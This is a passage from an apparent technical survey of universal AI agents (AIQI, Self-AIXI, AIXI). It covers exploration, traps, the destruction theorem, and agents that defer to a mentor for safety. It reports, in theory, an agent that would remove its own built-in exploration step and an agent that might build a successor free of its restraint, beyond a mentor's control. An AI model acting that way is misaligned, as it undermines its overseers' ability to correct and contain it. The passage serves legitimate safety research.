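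That last rule prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it will output $\alpha$ with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output $\alpha$, and if it always answered no, the program would always output $\alpha$, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs $\alpha$ exactly half the time, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random.

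An agent can use such an oracle to find any probability by repeated halving, and ten questions narrow it to an interval about 0.001 wide. If a program may run forever without an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so the probabilities still sum to 1.

For AIQI, Kim and Lee use the class of all return predictors that programs with access to a fixed reflective oracle can compute to any desired accuracy. Such programs can also compute the mixture of these predictors and AIQI's policy. If they can compute the environment too, they can compute the true distribution of AIQI's returns, so the class contains the correct predictor. AIQI must break ties between equally good actions at random, because the oracle can't always detect that two values are equal. No computer can run a reflective oracle, but at least one such oracle is limit computable.

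The same construction covers several interacting AIQI agents. Each treats the others as part of its environment, and with probability 1, after some time none of them could ever gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. For Thompson sampling agents, the corresponding theorem shows only that the probability that no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ in this way at time $t$ goes to 1 as $t$ grows.

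### Small games

Kim and Lee tested a simplified AIQI with a fast Bayesian predictor called context tree weighting. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that uses the same kind of predictor for its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. The tests were a three-card poker game, a 4 by 4 grid, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeated rock whenever it had just won with rock and otherwise played at random.

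AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time in all three games, over eight runs of each. Most of this advantage comes from speed, since AIQI doesn't simulate anything before it acts. It took 100,000 steps in each run, while MC-AIXI-CTW took 10,000. Kim and Lee also reduced the number of simulations MC-AIXI-CTW ran on the grid to keep running time manageable, and they note that it can reach optimal play with far more computation.

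The experiments barely test the theorem. AIQI used only 9 or 13 return levels, and its period equaled its horizon, which leaves out the extra steps that the proof needs. It also began by acting almost entirely at random and reduced the rate of random actions to 1% over time.

### Learning from another policy's history

By Hutter's self-optimising theorem, a Bayes agent can take over from another policy and act almost optimally, if some sequence of policies could do so in every environment in the class. AIQI lacks this strength. It may act poorly after taking over because it learns how much reward followed each action under the old policy, which may have made poor use of the opportunities those actions created.

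Kim and Lee prove this with an environment made up of short episodes. In the simplest version, each episode has two steps and gives a reward at the end: 1 for choosing action 1 twice, 0 for choosing action 1 and then something else, and 0.2 for starting with any other action. Suppose the old policy, after starting with action 1, repeats it only 10% of the time. Under that policy, starting with action 1 gives an average reward of 0.1, while starting with any other action gives 0.2.

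AIQI concludes that action 1 is a bad start and avoids it. A Bayes agent with the same history would know that taking action 1 twice in a row gives a reward of 1, and would do so. With $\gamma = 0.5$, AIQI's gap when it takes over is at least 0.175. This does not contradict the theorem about AIQI's long-run performance, which applies only to histories that AIQI itself produces.

### Self-AIXI and the swimmer

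AIQI developed from an earlier agent, Self-AIXI. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which has one mixture over environments and another, $\zeta$, over policies. It uses $\zeta$ to predict its own actions. At each step it chooses the action with the highest value, assuming it will then behave as $\zeta$ predicts, so it doesn't have to search through long plans. In the paper's experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two.

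Catt and colleagues also argued that Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's. They assumed that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which limits how much larger its expected shortfall can be after an action it would not take than after one it would. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the increase must be less than about 11%, even for the worst such action. They conjectured that this assumption holds except in some exotic classes.

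Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objected that the assumption practically amounts to the conclusion. In his example, an agent on an island would rather be on another one. It swims well, but once in the water it could choose to drown. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim. Self-AIXI has to predict what it will do in the water, and if it doesn't trust itself to swim, it stays on the shore and never learns whether it would have swum.

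Suppose that staying gives a reward of 1/2 per step, the crossing takes two steps without reward, the other island gives 1 per step and drowning gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, jumping is worth 0.81 to an agent that is certain it will swim. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to swimming, jumping is worth $0.81q$, so it jumps only if $q$ exceeds 0.617. Judged by the agent's own predictions, the assumption fails on the shore exactly when $q$ is below this threshold, so it holds only if the agent already trusts itself enough to jump. This is the same as the two-lever problem, except that the agent is uncertain about its own behaviour instead of a lever's reward.

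Catt and colleagues had also assumed that the policy class contains Self-AIXI itself, without giving an example of such a class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* used reflective oracles to construct one, but the problem of self-trust remained. Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent nearly certain to follow its policy is nearly optimal, but later marked the proof as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that a related agent, which has a single mixture over itself and its environment, converges to an optimal planner under additional assumptions about that mixture.

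Kim and Lee repair Self-AIXI by making it act at random at a small fixed rate, as AIQI does. The swimmer then eventually jumps in by accident, swims, and reaches the better island. Their proof for AIQI applies almost unchanged, without the assumption about untried actions, although both mixtures must still contain the truth. Self-AIXI neither rounds its returns nor cuts them off, so only the random actions leave a permanent gap. The gap's limit is $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.02 for $\tau = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

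## Traps: the case against exploring forever

An agent stuck in hell has a gap of zero by every standard of asymptotic optimality, because it can do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally".

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) groups asymptotic optimality with other criteria that permit catastrophic errors as long as the agent does as well as possible afterwards. Leike and Hutter object in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent could achieve weak asymptotic optimality by heading for a trap on purpose, because the best policy inside one is easy to find.

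Suppose a safe lever gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and a red lever leads either to heaven (reward 1 forever) or to hell (reward 0 forever). The agent assigns heaven a probability of 1%. If the red lever leads to heaven and the agent never pulls it, the agent's value stays 1/2 below the optimum forever. An agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment therefore has to pull the red lever at some point, although by its own beliefs this lowers its expected value from 0.5 to 0.01.

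### The destruction theorem

In their 2020 paper, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that this happens in every sufficiently dangerous environment. Their theorem covers any event that a history can contain, and they apply it to the agent's destruction. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect what it perceives, or that a particular person who read the history would say the agent had been destroyed.

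An event is *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps returning to some kind of situation in which a fixed computable plan of $k$ steps would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. A program must be able to tell from the history whether the agent is in such a situation, and $k$ and $\varepsilon$ must stay the same for the agent's whole life. If no such situation and plan exist, the event has become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its normal capacity.

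The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the true environment $\mu$ does not approach 1, a condition called No Heaven. An agent that received nearly the maximum reward forever could stop exploring without losing anything. The condition still allows individual rewards of 1 to occur infinitely often.

**Theorem.** If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in an environment without heaven, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The agent therefore ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

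Most of the work is in a lemma, which says that the agent tries everything. Take any computable plan of $m$ steps and any recognisable situation that recurs forever. With probability 1, the agent carries out the whole plan from that situation infinitely often. The proof resembles the one for the up-and-down environments:

1. Suppose the agent completes the plan only $n$ times. Let $\nu$ be a twin of $\mu$ that behaves identically until completion number $n+1$. The last step of that completion pays 1, and so does every step after it. A program for $\nu$ needs only $\mu$, the plan, a test for the situation and the number $n$, so $\nu$ is computable.
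2. The agent never reaches completion $n+1$, so it sees the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1 by some fixed margin.
3. Whenever the agent is one step away from completing the plan, the optimal value in $\nu$ is 1. If this happened infinitely often, the gap would keep returning to at least that margin, and the agent would not be strongly optimal in $\nu$.
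4. For a one-step plan, the agent is one step away every time the situation recurs, so it must take that step infinitely often. It is then infinitely often one step away from completing any two-step plan that starts the same way, so it completes those too, and so on for every length.

The theorem follows quickly. If destruction remains accessible, the agent carries out the destructive plan again and again, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The probability of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most

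$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 459 attempts.

Cohen and colleagues state a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, covering situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time. The published proof has a gap for plans of more than one step. It shows that the agent can't spend a lasting share of its time one step from completing the plan, but then assumes that the agent can be there only finitely often. Longer plans need a different argument, which works if the imagined heaven is worth pursuing from the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a safe reward of 1/2 and no reward on the way, heaven at the last step of a seven-step plan is initially worth $0.9^6 = 0.531$, so the agent has to try it. At the last step of an eight-step plan, it is initially worth 0.478, so weak optimality doesn't require the agent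 to finish. BayesExp would still finish such plans because it explores for whole horizons.

The paper also applies the weak theorem to Thompson sampling, which is proven to be optimal in mean. This makes no difference for one-step plans, because if the expected gap goes to zero, so does its average over time.

### What the theorem adds

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in environments without traps will fall into traps if there are any. The theorem shows that asymptotically optimal agents cannot stay out of danger either, even though asymptotic optimality is less demanding than low regret because it ignores earlier losses.

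The theorem gives no date for the destruction, and it requires danger that persists. If a robot's only dangerous staircase disappears after step 1,000, the robot may well survive intact. The robot would still count as incapacitated under the theorem, because "inaccessible" covers a fence around the stairs as well as the loss of the robot's legs. Cohen and colleagues accept that such cases exist, and give the example of a chess program that never had the means to destroy itself. For an agent in the physical world, destruction seems more likely than incapacitation.

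A designer could violate the No Heaven assumption by giving the agent nearly the maximum reward forever. The theorem would then no longer apply, but according to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq would still try everything, because high rewards alone don't stop them from exploring. AIQI, which is only nearly optimal, is no safer. With two actions and a random-action rate of 0.001, it pulls the red lever at least once every 2,000 steps on average.

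### Is stopping a fault?

One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have jumped to find out, but he thought he probably couldn't fly and never tried. It still bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something enormous.

A Bayes agent jumps only if it thinks the odds are good enough, and irreversible tests need much better odds than reversible ones. The table shows the belief in success that a Bayes agent needs before a test can be worthwhile, if the safe option pays 1/2 and success pays 1 forever:

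| What a failed test costs | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| One step without reward | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| Three steps without reward | 0.213 | 0.0288 |
| All later reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A more patient agent is more willing to run the first two tests, because the loss is smaller relative to later rewards. Patience has no effect on the third test, where success is worth 1 and failure 0 at any $\gamma$. A growing horizon therefore makes a Bayes agent more willing to risk mistakes it can recover from, but not traps.

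For this reason Cohen and colleagues say that AIXI's decision to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior". *Musings on Exploration* makes the same case more strongly. It lists actions that nobody should explore, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. It also predicts that an agent with a built-in exploration step would eventually remove it, because by AIXI's beliefs no policy with added exploration has a higher expected value than AIXI's.

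The essay's claim that infinite exploration guarantees catastrophe is slightly too strong. An agent that plays down with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores forever but completes only finitely many runs of three downs, so it has some chance of never springing a trap that needs three. It may also never find a prize that needs three. An agent certain to find every such prize is also certain to spring the trap.

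The argument from AIXI's own beliefs is correct, but Leike and Hutter object that it applies to every Bayes agent, including one whose dogmatic prior keeps it in the corner of a harmless maze. How much a Bayes agent explores and whether it is careful about the right things both depend on its prior. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) likewise note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's prior may keep it out of traps or lead it into them.

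Steering AIXI into a trap takes no more bias than making it timid. A universal prior can give weight 127/128 to an environment in which the red lever leads to heaven, and the remaining 1/128 to an ordinary mixture. This is the same seven-bit bias that produced the dogmatic prior. With $\gamma = 0.9$, pulling the red lever at once is then worth at least 0.992, and any other first action is worth at most 0.950. AIXI pulls the lever at step 1, and if the lever actually leads to hell, it loses everything without having explored at all by its own beliefs. BayesExp's long-run guarantee holds for every such prior, which was the original attraction of asymptotic optimality, but BayesExp will also eventually pull the lever under every prior.

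### Certainty and cost

*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 paper whose authors include Orseau and Hutter, presents it as natural for AIXI to stop exploring once it has "sufficient certainty" about its environment.

But an agent can stop exploring while it is far from certain, as the agent in the three-step corridor did. In the red lever example, even an agent that gives heaven a probability of 49% never runs the test.

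Equal certainty can also lead to opposite behaviour. Return to the two levers from the beginning, where a failed pull of B costs one step, and let the agent believe with probability 1% that B always pays 1. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and a safe reward of $b$, it tries B if its belief exceeds

$$\frac{b(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma b}$$

With $b = 0.5$ the threshold is 9.1%, and the agent never tries B. With $b = 0.05$ it is 0.52%, and the agent tries B immediately. Its beliefs about B are identical in both cases, so its choice depends on whether it expects to gain more than it loses by testing B, not on how certain it is.

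The paper's other remark, that AIXI explores only where it expects this to be useful, is therefore the better description. The paper also defines AIXI's optimality as the highest expected reward under the universal prior, not the highest reward in each environment. By that definition, AIXI is not malfunctioning when it stops exploring. It still loses reward in every environment where the untested option was good, and an outside observer with information that AIXI's prior lacks may have grounds to call stopping a mistake.

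### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that designers should simply return to AIXI. They compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to keep their children in places where they might break an arm but not their neck. By the time the children are on their own, they should know enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

The agent Mentee never explores by itself. At each step it either takes the Bayes-optimal action or lets a mentor choose, where the mentor is a person or program the designer trusts. The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, and the formula is nearly the same as Inq's. If the horizon is bounded and Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, then with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring goes to zero and its value eventually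 at least matches what the mentor's policy would achieve from the same position.

Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid in which each square held a trap with probability 0.2. A trap gave a reward of −30 per step forever, while a dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. The comparison favours Mentee, since only Mentee had a mentor who knew where the traps were. But the other three agents did explore until they fell into traps, as the theorem predicts.

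Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but its own actions carry no such guarantee. It may walk into a trap because it wrongly expects a reward there. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed this with an agent that reverses the optimist's rule. It collects its most probable hypotheses until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its beliefs, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

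$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value under these models exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. As with Mentee, the agent defers less and less often, and its value at least matches the mentor's in the long run.

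The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For an event $E$ that a program can recognise within given limits on time and memory, the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

The proof uses the same device as the dogmatic prior. Let $\mu_E$ be identical to the true environment $\mu$, except that every reward is 0 once $E$ has happened. Until then the two make the same predictions, so the weight of $\mu_E$ stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the weight of $\mu$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent always considers $\mu_E$. Any plan that triggers $E$ immediately then has a worst case of 0, so the agent prefers another plan or asks the mentor. With the dogmatic prior, a threat that no evidence could refute trapped AIXI in a foolish policy. Here such a threat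 keeps the agent from doing things that nobody has tried, even if the designer doesn't know what $E$ is.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $\mu$ has prior weight $2^{-20}$ and $c_E$ is $2^{-7}$, a 99% guarantee lets the agent ignore only about one part in 13 billion of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight. If its weight rose to 1/2, the agent could ignore one part in 25,600.

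Ebtekar and Cohen's agent gets a similar effect from ordinary Bayesian planning. Its prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, while the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below, and also at random times for exploration. If the prior gives probability $p$ to the hypothesis that some new event brings $-L$ forever, the expected value after that event is at most

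$$1 - (L+1)\,p$$

For $p = 2^{-20}$, an $L$ of about two million is enough to trigger the handover. Events that are simpler to describe have a larger $p$, so a large enough $L$ guarantees that the agent's own planning never causes any sufficiently simple event before a mentor has.

Unlike the earlier papers, this one proves a rate. In the first $T$ steps, the expected number of steps at which the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, for any $\epsilon > 0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the settings in the theorem, an agent of age one million still starts a mentor phase with probability 1% per step. Each phase lasts 23 steps, so mentors control the agent about 19% of the time. At age one billion, they control it about 3% of the time. The bound on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to $L$. For $L$ equal to two million and a prior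 weight of $2^{-20}$ on the true environment, the bound is about 277 million.

All three performance guarantees compare the agent with its mentor from the agent's own position, so an agent in a trap would still satisfy them, because the mentor could do no better there. Protection against traps has to come from the separate safety theorems, which are only as good as the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that these theorems also block good outcomes. If a simple event marks an achievement beyond any mentor's ability, their agent will not bring it about either. They also leave open the possibility that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop that successor.
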